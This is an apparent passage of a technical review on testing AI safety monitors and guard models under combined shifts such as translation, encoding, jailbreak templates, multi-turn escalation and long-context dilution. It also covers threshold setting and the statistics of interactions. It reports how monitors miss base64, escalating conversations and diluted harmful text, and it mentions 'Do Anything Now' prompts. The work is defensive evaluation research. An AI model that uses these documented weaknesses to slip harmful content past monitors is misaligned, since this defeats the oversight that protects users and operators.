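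This experiment included no jailbreaks or encodings. A separate threshold for each language might work well for plain text but fail on encoded text, because the operator's software may not be able to identify the text's language. It is also unknown whether a jailbreak would lower the scores by a similar amount in every language or make harmful and harmless requests impossible to separate.

### Pairs of techniques in Italian conversations

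Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) classified jailbreak techniques in *Guarding the Guardrails* and recorded which ones people combined. They had 48 students attack Minerva 7B, mostly in Italian. The model was trained on Italian and English. The attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6%).

The most effective pair of techniques, making the model begin its answer in a set way and mixing legitimate aims with harmful ones, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which combine a fictional persona with instructions to ignore the rules, succeeded in 7 of 22. Encoding and other ways of disguising text succeeded in 13 of 139, compared with 7 of 110 for direct requests.

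These counts are too small to show that combining techniques helped. A 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 20 runs from about 15% to 52%, and the researchers picked this pair because it had done best. Attacks that controlled the start of the answer succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, almost the same as the 30% for the pair. The students also chose their own techniques and worked on different tasks, one of which had a success rate of 48%. A pair could therefore look effective because students used it on an easy task.

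The study also tested GPT-5 as a prompted monitor on 91 successful attacks. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and identified 65.9% of the attacks as jailbreak attempts, or 78.0% when the researchers added their list of techniques to its instructions. This is a rare measurement of recall on multi-turn jailbreaks that are mostly in a language other than English. But the test included no benign conversations for estimating false positives, and no plain or single-turn versions of the same requests for estimating how much each shift contributed.

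### What the incomplete tests can support

More of these studies tested Llama Guard 3 8B than any other monitor. Its results, together with those of Bassani and Sanchez, cover seven of the eight combinations if the altered Russian text counts as encoding:

| Shifts | Recall of Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 59%, 82% and 99% on three sets of English requests |
| Language | 50% in nine Southeast Asian languages, 57% in Russian, 33% in Zulu |
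| Encoding | 3% in base64, 5% and 26% in two ciphers, 0% in Morse code |
| Jailbreak | 90% on average inside 84 templates, 71% on prompt injections |
| Language and encoding | 62% in altered Russian |
| Language and jailbreak | 41% in ten languages, 60% on Russian prompt injections |
| Encoding and jailbreak | 13% on encrypted code-completion tasks, with the attacker choosing the best of eight |
| All three | not measured |

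Recall on plain English requests varies by 40 percentage points between studies, more than most of the differences between rows. Subtracting one study's result from another's would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of the shifts. For instance, recall is 62% on altered Russian requests but 59% on one set of plain English requests.

Base64 alone leaves this monitor with almost no recall, so an operator whose model can read base64 already has a serious problem. Llama Guard missed more than half of the jailbreaks in SEALGuard's ten languages, a poor result however much each shift contributed. GPT-5's results suggest that stronger monitors can handle translated jailbreaks much better. None of the studies shows how a monitor that can handle each shift alone performs when all three occur together.

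One team could test all eight combinations of language, encoding and jailbreak with fairly little work. With 200 harmful and 200 benign requests, the test would have 3,200 cases. People would need to check the translations of the 400 requests and the jailbreak template, and software could then build the remaining cases.

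## Attacks spread over several turns or placed in long contexts

An attack spread over eight messages differs from a single harmful request in several ways. The monitor has more text to read. The attacker can split the harmful content so that no message contains all of it, and can gradually change the subject from something harmless to something the model would have refused at the start. The model's earlier replies are also in the context, and they may make further help seem like the natural next step. The attacker also gets more attempts, because studies often count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation gives harmful help.

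A single "multi-turn" result combines all of these differences. For instance, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed 9% of short attacks and 26% of multi-turn ones, and any of the differences could explain the gap.

The result also depends on how much of the conversation the monitor reads. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguish monitors that read one turn, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the attacks that defeat single-turn monitors as those in which the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the threshold when read alone, and a monitor that reads the history can still detect the harm. A monitor's miss rate on these attacks is hard to interpret unless the tester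 reports how much of the conversation it read.

### Length compared with escalation

Li and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on four protected models, making each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench in three ways. In the direct version, they asked once. In the persistent version, they repeated the request, slightly reworded, after each refusal, up to ten times. In the escalating version, they began with safe, related topics and moved gradually to more sensitive ones before making the request, within ten turns. The table shows the attack success rates.

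| Protected model | Direct | Persistent | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Escalation raised it by 35 to 59 points more than persistence did, so the longer conversation and extra attempts explain little of escalation's effect on these models. All of the models are well behind current ones.

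The comparison doesn't show which part of the escalation matters. The model may be responding to its own earlier help as much as to the gradual change of subject, because an escalating conversation fills up with helpful replies rather than the refusals that fill a persistent one.

A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions that came before the harmful request. Across seven open models, the success rate averaged 89% when these questions became steadily more harmful, 77% when they all stayed mild, and 60% when questions of varying severity came in random order. The rates differed widely between models. On Llama 3 they were 82%, 46% and 48%, but on Vicuna 7B they were 96%, 96% and 24%, so mild questions worked as well on Vicuna as escalating ones.

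The pace of escalation can also matter. Among four-step attacks with the same final severity, success rates on Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96%, depending on how the increases were spaced. Some of this variation is probably noise, since steady escalation on that model succeeded 82% of the time in one experiment and 68% in the other, with only 50 requests in each. Still, "four turns" is too vague a description of a test cell, so the tester should also record how the conversation develops.

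These rates may be a poor guide to which conversations a monitor misses. A persistent attacker states the harmful request openly up to ten times, which gives a monitor up to ten chances to flag it, while an escalating attacker may state it openly once or never.

### The same attack under different system prompts

Both earlier replies and the system prompt can change how a model responds to an attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* studies the effect of the system prompt. The researchers created jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests with each model in its default state, then sent the same text to that model under five system prompts, each describing a personality.

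One automated attack succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B in its default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. Describing a personality can also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt described an agreeable person. At least one personality raised the success rate above the default in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack.

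The study tested the personality and the jailbreak separately as well as together, so it can be used to check for an interaction. Plain harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time in every state. For Llama 2 7B, the success rate was therefore 0% with the conscientious personality alone. It was 2% with the jailbreak alone and 58% with both, whereas adding the separate effects would predict 2%. This could be a threshold effect, in which the personality moves the model closer to complying but not far enough for a plain request to succeed. However, the same personality changed the success rate by no more than 4 points under the other two attacks on this model, so it didn't weaken the model's defences in general.

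The jump to 58% also depends on the requests. When the researchers repeated that attack on two other collections of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers in any state. For Llama 2 13B, the attack's success rate on one of these collections still ranged from 7% to 50%, compared with 27% by default.

Ordinary role prompts can have similar effects. The researchers tested 15 from a public collection on the original 50 requests. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 14% by default, 4% when the prompt made the model a performance engineer, and 64% when it made the model a philosophy tutor.

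A text monitor that reads only the user's message would give these attacks the same score in every state, even if they were much more dangerous in some states than in others, so its recall on successful attacks could change. An activation probe might respond differently, because the system prompt changes the activations. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers found a direction in the activations that predicted whether an attack would succeed, and the average position along it changed with the system prompt. A threshold set under one system prompt may therefore need checking under another. The study didn't vary conversation history or tool use, so it can't show whether several turns of ordinary chat would have similar effects.

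### Separating the parts in a monitor test

A tester can separate the parts of a multi-turn shift by editing recorded conversations. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) uses this approach on protected models, keeping the attacker's later messages unchanged and removing earlier ones to see how much history the attack needs. For a monitor, the tester could make these versions of each harmful request:

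| Version | More text | Harm split up | Subject changes gradually | Model's replies in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | no | no | no | no |
| Request inside unrelated text | yes | no | no | no |
| Request after unrelated chat | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attacker's messages only, shuffled | yes | yes | no | no |
| Attacker's messages only, in order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Full escalating conversation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

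If recall is much lower on the full conversation than on the attacker's messages alone, the model's replies are helping to hide the attack. If recall is the same whether the messages are shuffled or in order, the gradual change of subject isn't hiding the attack. Shuffling can make a conversation meaningless, so the tester needs to check that the shuffled version is still harmful. A text monitor can run on each version directly, but an activation probe needs the protected model to process every version again.

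Benign conversations need the same number of turns as the harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues found that CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations, fails this test. Every conversation labelled harmful has three user messages and the rest have one, so counting messages gives an AUROC of 1.0.

They built a replacement in which every conversation has eight user turns and each harmful one is paired with a benign one on the same topic. Three existing monitors scored close to 1.0 on a reworded version, which suggests that the test is still too easy. One of them, Llama Guard 3 1B, had done no better than guessing on Shan and Yang's prompts. On conversations written by people, its AUROC fell to 0.695, while the small monitor Qwen3Guard 0.6B scored 0.997. All of those conversations had three user turns, but the harmful ones came from a red-teaming collection and the benign ones from ordinary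 chats, so a monitor could have told them apart by style or subject.

### How to combine scores over a long text

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for turning those scores into one. Suppose it gives each harmful token a score of 0.9 and each benign token 0.1. If 10 of 100 tokens are harmful, the average is

(10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.18

and if 10 of 10,000 are harmful, it is

(10 × 0.9 + 9,990 × 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.1008.

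A threshold of 0.15 catches the short text but misses the long one. Lowering the threshold to 0.1005 wouldn't help in practice, because the averages of real benign texts differ by much more than 0.0008.

Taking the highest token score gives 0.9 for both texts, so length no longer lowers the harmful text's score. But benign tokens sometimes score high by accident. If each benign token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a benign text of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing at least one such token, and a benign text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. The false positive rate rises with length even though the probe is equally accurate on every token.

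In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an averaging probe missed nearly every long-context attack. A probe that added up the highest scores from 20 separate scoring functions missed none, but it flagged 82.14% of long everyday prompts, compared with 1.12% of short ones. Multi-turn conversations also caused false alarms. A linear probe that took the peak of a moving average flagged 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 16.78% of short benign cybersecurity questions.

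The rule in their selected probe, the highest ten-token average, is a compromise. One accidental high score has little effect, because the other nine tokens in the window pull the average down. In the invented example, the three rules give these scores:

| Text | Average | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 10 harmful ones together | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 tokens, 10 harmful ones spread evenly | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
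| 10,000 tokens, 10 harmful ones together | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 tokens, 10 harmful ones far apart | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 benign tokens, one high by accident | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Suppose a monitor flags a text if its average token score exceeds 0.15 or if the average over any ten consecutive tokens exceeds 0.80. It catches harmful tokens when they are grouped together in a long text or spread out in a short one. It misses them when they are spread far apart in a long text, because both averages are then almost the same as for a benign text. The two shifts reinforce each other, and testing length and splitting separately would not reveal this.

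Real probes have one advantage over this example. The protected model's activations at each token reflect the earlier text, so a late token may score high once the pieces of a request add up to something harmful. Measuring how often this happens requires a test.

### Dilution in text classifiers

Text classifiers also tend to miss short harmful passages in long texts, although they don't average token scores in this way. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful samples in Wikipedia text and tested 13 guardrail models at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1%.

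To find out how much of this drop came from length alone, they also repeated each harmful sample until it filled the text. Recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, or about 18 points, compared with 51 when benign text supplied the extra length. Dilution therefore probably caused most of the 51-point drop. This estimate is approximate because a passage repeated for thousands of words is itself an unusual input.

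The monitors failed in different ways:

| Monitor | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 69% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% |

ShieldGemma flagged nothing at the greatest length. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors on both harmful and benign texts, so its false positives don't necessarily indicate excessive caution. gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it gives a verdict, performed best of the four on long texts.

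Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the models to look for the cause. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a fifth and a third of its original level. When they removed the filler, recall across all lengths rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead kept an equally short piece of filler and removed the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the text alone didn't help.

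One remedy is to divide a long text into chunks and classify each one, which improved the average results of the six models by 22% across five benchmarks. Like taking a maximum over tokens, chunking raises the risk of false alarms, because every extra chunk is another chance for one. It could also put the parts of a split request in different chunks. The main test can't measure this, because each harmful sample stayed in one piece.

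### A recurrent probe on agent conversations

The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam uses a learned memory instead of a fixed rule such as an average. It keeps a 128-number summary, updates it at every token, and calculates the current score from it. This probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for a similar probe without memory.

Some of the probe's lead over the prompted model Kimi K3, which caught 72.7% of harmful passages, comes from a looser threshold. At the setting Alfano and colleagues used for these figures, the probe flagged 10.83% of benign passages and Kimi K3 flagged 7.21%. The probe was still better at a stricter setting, where it caught 65.0% of harmful passages with a false positive rate of 1.59%, while Kimi K3 caught 27.7% with a rate of 0.85%. On whole conversations, recall was almost equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The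 probe's main advantage is therefore in locating the harm, which matters if an operator wants to block one reply and let the conversation continue.

Even so, the probe's first flag often came late. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, it came after the first harmful passage had ended, and in 168 the probe flagged nothing. The probe also flagged 21.0% of benign passages in harmful conversations, compared with 0.80% in wholly benign ones. Its memory might let earlier passages affect how it classifies later ones, although the researchers checked some of these flags and found that many of the passages seemed harmful after all.

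The test conversations combine many shifts. They have several turns and include tool results, and their median length is about 19,000 tokens, with the longest above 221,000. Some come from real use, some from automated red teaming and some from outside suppliers. Alfano and colleagues isolated three of the differences within the red-teaming data by training a probe under one condition and testing it under another. They measured the effect with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%:

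| Difference between training and test | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Which model generated the conversation | 0.029 |
| Simulated or real tools | 0.012 |
| Direct or adversarial requests | 0.007 |

These losses add up to less than 0.05. But a probe trained only on the red-teaming data scored 0.698 on conversations from the other sources, compared with 0.836 for one whose training data included those sources. That loss of 0.138 is nearly three times the sum of the isolated losses, which shows that a probe can pass several isolated tests and still do much worse on data from a new source. It doesn't prove that the three shifts interact, because changing the source also changes the subjects, the users and probably much else.

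Alfano and colleagues never tested the three differences together. They also didn't separate the number of turns from the length of the text, or report results by language or encoding.

### Turn count crossed with other shifts

No published monitor test appears to cross the number of turns with language or jailbreak type. The nearest examples test protected models rather than monitors. Marx and Dunaiski used single requests and conversations in English and four other languages, but the two formats had different underlying requests, so their language effects can't be compared directly. SafeDialBench, which *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes, has 4,053 dialogues covering seven jailbreak strategies. It can show which strategies work best in conversation, but it would need single-turn versions of the dialogues to show whether conversation makes the strategies more effective.

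*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and finds that the multi-turn attacks expose more weaknesses. However, a separate attack generator produced the single-turn prompts, so the method of attack changed along with the number of turns. *SafeMT* (2025) tests conversations that include images and last one, two, four, six or eight turns. Harmful responses generally became more common as the number of turns rose.

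Single-turn results can also mislead someone choosing between models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked models separately on single requests and on conversations, all in Chinese. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first on conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. Rankings of monitors might also change between single requests and conversations.

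*UniGuard* (2026) uses a language model to turn each training sample into a multi-turn conversation, a record of an AI agent at work, and a record of several agents working together. A tester could use the same method to create matched cases for a test that varies both format and language. They would turn a fixed set of harmful and benign requests into conversations, then translate both the requests and the conversations. Comparing results across the four sets would show whether a monitor loses more recall in conversation when the language also changes.

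## Setting thresholds and analysing the results

The operator of a deployed monitor doesn't know whether an incoming request is plain, translated, or translated and placed in a role-play, so one threshold has to work for all of them. The tester should likewise set one threshold on calibration data, record it, and apply it unchanged to every cell.

Choosing the best threshold for each cell after testing would overstate the performance an operator could get from the monitor, because operators don't have the labels needed to choose it. The overstatement can be large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested activation probes on datasets left out of their training and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another.

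### Choosing the calibration data

Testers often set the threshold from benign prompts alone. To flag 5% of benign traffic, they score a sample of benign prompts and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the sample exceeds. This works only if the sample resembles the benign traffic.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set monitors' thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to real users' prompts. One monitor, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and benign prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign user prompts, depending on the protected model. The researchers had only 200 calibration prompts, but they calculate that chance alone would rarely raise the rate above about 9%.

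Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to about 5%. The stricter threshold also reduced the monitor's average recall on Llama 2 across twelve kinds of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Stricter false-positive targets need more calibration data. With 200 benign prompts, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate depends on the ten highest scores. At 0.1%, the target Cunningham and colleagues used, it would take 10,000 benign prompts to have ten scores above the threshold.

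### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

A shift can damage a monitor's scores in three ways. It can make them worse at ranking harmful cases above benign ones, which is what AUROC measures. It can make them inaccurate as probabilities. It can also move them up or down, so that a threshold that worked on the calibration data no longer does.

The second problem is calibration. A monitor is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores near 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. To measure calibration error, testers group cases by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of harmful cases, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

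*Measuring the Wrong Thing* measures all three kinds of damage for its harmfulness score. It reports performance at a threshold as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses)

A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1. In the invented test of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign cases, the monitor correctly flagged 80 harmful cases, missed 20 and wrongly flagged 10 benign ones, so its F1 is 160/190, or about 0.84.

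The researchers froze a threshold of 0.5, then chose a new threshold for each dataset using a labelled sample from it:

| Prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, frozen threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English after round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
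| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak-style prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at the frozen threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. The researchers conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. However, a new threshold raised F1 only to 0.664, so the badly placed threshold accounts for less than a third of the drop in F1.

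Much of the rest probably comes from the mix of prompts. F1 depends on how many benign cases a test includes, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. If the invented test had 10,000 benign cases instead of 1,000, the same 1% false positive rate would produce 100 false flags, and F1 would drop from 0.84 to 0.57. When the researchers gave harmful and benign prompts equal weight in every dataset, a threshold chosen on the original data had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold.

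A second experiment gives better evidence that thresholds transfer badly, because its results don't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. The researchers set a threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and it flagged 1.2% of new benign prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak, it flagged 0.2% of benign prompts and 3% of harmful ones, while a threshold fitted to WildJailbreak would have caught 25% of the harmful prompts. Testers should therefore report recall and the false positive rate for each cell, not just F1.

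Separate measurements also help a developer choose a fix, because a new threshold helps only if the scores still rank examples well after the shift. Rescaling the scores to make them better probabilities can increase calibration error on shifted data. A correction fitted on the original data reduced the error there from 0.045 to 0.009, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on the round-trip translations.

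AUROC can stay high while recall falls sharply. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 850 harmful requests with and without a machine-generated suffix. On Llama 2, adding the suffix lowered AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.940, but recall fell from 93.5% to 11.2% at a false positive rate of about 5% because the scores had bunched just below the threshold. In a related set of attacks with the same kind of suffix, lowering the threshold slightly raised recall from 11% to 100% and the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. A tester can reveal this sensitivity to the threshold by choosing two or three thresholds in advance and reporting every cell at each of them.

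### False positives under combined shifts

Monitors can fail as badly on benign cases as on harmful ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested monitors that detect prompt injections. The best of the three they trained, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts. But it flagged 38.3% of benign prompts on security-related topics. When Shire and Kim added a prefix resembling a system instruction to some of these prompts, the false positive rate reached 91.8%.

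The last figure is for a combined shift, since those prompts had both an unusual topic and the prefix. Shire and Kim didn't add the prefix to ordinary benign prompts, so the false positive rate for the prefix alone is unknown. The two effects would be additive only if that rate were about 55% (91.8 − 38.3 + 1.2). This estimate is approximate because the prefix test used only some of the security prompts.

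Moving the threshold couldn't fix the false positives on security prompts, because in one training run 32% of the benign ones scored at least 0.9, as high as obvious attacks. Shire and Kim also rescaled the scores. This roughly halved the calibration error on ordinary data, but the false positive rate on security prompts stayed at 38.3% because the rescaling made extreme scores more moderate without moving any across the 0.5 threshold.

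*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a similar failure in a monitor that compares texts for similarity. The chosen threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models, but at that threshold the monitor flagged 15 of 192 new benign replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The new replies came from different request templates and source formats, so the test can't show which change caused the false alarms, or whether it took both.

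### Test cases from familiar sources

A monitor can also do well because the test cases come from the same sources as its training data. Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 benign security prompts to the training data. The DeBERTa monitor's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they wrote in a similar way, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security prompts from public collections.

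Fomin measured this effect on AUROC. When training and test prompts came from the same 18 datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points, the loss that David and Fomin cite. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

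The cause is still uncertain. A different probe scored each left-out dataset, so part of the gap might come from differences in scale between the probes. Removing the features that Fomin identified as dataset-specific also made almost no difference to performance.

In a combined-shift test, familiar requests probably inflate recall most in the baseline cell, where they look most like the training data. Each shift would then seem to reduce recall more than it would for unfamiliar requests. Testers can avoid this by taking all the base requests from sources the developers didn't use.

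### Measuring an interaction

Suppose a tester runs 400 harmful cases in each of four cells, with the threshold frozen:

| Cell | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 392 | 8 | 98% |
| Translated | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Role-play | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| Translated and in a role-play | 240 | 160 | 60% |

Translation alone costs 8 points and role-play alone costs 13, so addition predicts 77% for the combination. The interaction in percentage points is the measured recall minus this prediction:

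60 − (90 + 85 − 98) = −17

To find the uncertainty, treat the four cells as separate samples. A recall R measured on n cases has a variance of R(1 − R)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.00119

The square root is the standard error, 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the interaction extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −24 to −10 points. The loss under the combined shift is clearly larger than the two separate losses added together.

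The result is different on the log-odds scale, where recall is 3.89 for plain requests, 2.20 for translated ones, 1.73 for role-plays and 0.41 for translated role-plays. The predicted value for the combination is 2.20 + 1.73 − 3.89 = 0.04, or a recall of 51%. The measured recall is higher, at 60%, so the interaction is positive, at 0.41 − 0.04 = +0.37.

The variance of each log-odds value is one divided by the number flagged, plus one divided by the number missed. The variances of the four cells add up to 0.185, so the standard error is 0.43 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to +1.21. This interval includes zero, so the interaction is indistinguishable from zero. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the plain cell, because it had only eight misses. Given that uncertainty, the log-odds rule could have predicted anything from 31% to 70% recall.

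The best scale depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how many harmful requests will get through needs percentage points. Out of 1,000 translated role-plays, adding the effects of the two shifts predicts 230 misses, but the monitor would actually miss 400. A hidden scale such as log-odds is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the two shifts together create a special weakness. On the probit scale, predicted recall is 60.4%, almost exactly the measured value, so these results fit a threshold model in which each shift lowers the scores by a fixed amount. The developer therefore has no strong reason to look for a flaw specific to translated role-plays, even though the monitor misses 40% of them.

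If the monitor gives raw scores, the developer can look for an interaction directly in the scores. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* found an interaction of −0.257 between harm and wrapping, with a 95% interval from −0.359 to −0.158. Its 200 base requests were enough for this estimate, partly because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no flag. However, the scores were limited to the range 0 to 1, so an interaction could appear just because some scores were close to a limit.

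### Pairing and clustering

The interval from −24 to −10 assumes that each cell has its own 400 requests. If the same 400 base requests appear in all four cells, the tester can calculate the interaction for each request and average the results. With 1 for a flag and 0 for a miss, the value for one request is

(combined − translated) − (role-play − plain)

The invented results might break down like this:

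| Cells in which the monitor missed the request | Requests | Value for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0 |
| Combined only | 85 | −1 |
| Translated and combined | 15 | 0 |
| Role-play and combined | 35 | 0 |
| All except plain | 17 | +1 |
| All four | 8 | 0 |

The average is (17 − 85)/400, or −17 points, as before. But the standard error, calculated from the spread of these values, is now 2.4 points instead of 3.5, and the interval narrows to between −22 and −12. With unpaired requests, the tester would have needed about twice as many for the same precision. The table also shows 85 requests that the monitor caught in every isolated test but missed in the combination.

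*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. It helps when some questions are hard for both models or, in this case, when some requests are hard to catch in every cell.

Several versions of one request within a cell have the opposite effect, because they add less information than the same number of independent requests. Miller describes a maths test whose 2,500 questions were 250 problems, each written in several languages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error about half its true size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error came out at about a third of its true size.

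If a cell contains m versions of each request, and the results for any two versions have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent cases. If the 400 cases in each cell were 80 requests, each in five wordings, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance without pairing would triple, and the interval for the interaction would widen to about −29 to −5 points.

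A simple way to handle both pairing and clustering is to resample whole base requests, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. The tester draws 80 times at random from the 80 requests, allowing repeats, and keeps every version of each drawn request in every cell. They then recalculate the interaction, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

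Ignoring clusters can make a study look much larger than it is. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports 23 results for different models, attacks and judges, all from the same pool of 200 base requests. The paper calculates that these are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results, so it doesn't test whether the number of results in the same direction is significant.

Prompts that share a template also form a cluster. If all 400 role-plays use the same story, the interval applies only to that story. Retraining adds more variation. In Shire and Kim's study, resampling the security prompts from public collections gave an interval of 28.8% to 34.2% for the DeBERTa monitor's false positive rate, but the rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. An operator assessing one trained copy needs only the uncertainty from resampling prompts, while someone assessing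 the design must also include the variation between training runs.

### How many cases an interaction needs

Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many cases as measuring a main effect of the same size. Suppose a tester divides N cases equally among the four cells, and each case's result has variance v. Each cell has N/4 cases, so its recall has variance 4v/N.

The main effect of translation is the average of two differences, one for requests outside a role-play and one for requests inside it:

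½ × [(translated − plain) + (combined − role-play)]

The variance of the main effect is ¼ × 4 × 4v/N, or 4v/N. The interaction subtracts one difference from the other without halving the result, so its variance is 4 × 4v/N, or 16v/N. Reducing that to 4v/N takes four times as many cases. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes sixteen times as many.

The ratio is smaller if the tester only compares the translated cell with the plain one. That difference has a variance of 8v/N, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many cases.

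For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error should be no more than the size of the interaction divided by 2.8. If recall is roughly as in the invented test, detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 370 cases per cell, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 1,500. If every cell uses the same requests and the results are as closely related as in the table above, about 180 cases per cell are enough for 10 points and about 710 for 5 points.

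A prompted monitor adds noise because it may give different verdicts on the same case. Miller suggests running each case several times and averaging the results. In one worked example, running each case twice reduced the variance by a third and running it four times reduced it by half, but no number of runs could reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random just for the test, because that changes the behaviour under study.

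A test that is too small will often miss a real interaction. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* examined whether its score's relationship with attack success differed between jailbreak wrappers, and first simulated the statistical test it would use. In the simulations, the test reported a difference about 16% of the time, both when there was none and when the relationship was completely reversed for one wrapper. The paper therefore didn't treat a negative result as evidence that the wrappers were alike.

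### Testing many combinations

Four shifts with three settings each give 24 combinations of two shifts, each with an interaction to test. If no interaction were real and the tests were independent, a tester using the 5% level would still have a 71% chance of getting at least one false positive.

In practice the tests share cells, which usually lowers the chance that at least one of them finds a false difference, but not by enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six tests found a false difference 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

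The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which reduced the false alarms in that simulation to 4%. With 24 interactions, each must be significant at the 0.2% level, or about 3.1 standard errors from zero. The −17 points in the invented test are 4.9 standard errors from zero, so that interaction would remain significant. Holm's correction applies the same strict level to the strongest result and relaxes it for each later one, so it finds at least as many real effects. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models, 5 of the 15 differences looked significant before correction and 3 remained significant after either method. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, clusters and such corrections.

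A tester needs to correct for multiple comparisons when claiming that a particular cell is unusually bad, but not when claiming that every cell has acceptable recall, provided each cell passes its own test. The second claim fails if any cell fails, so testing more cells makes it harder to pass by luck.

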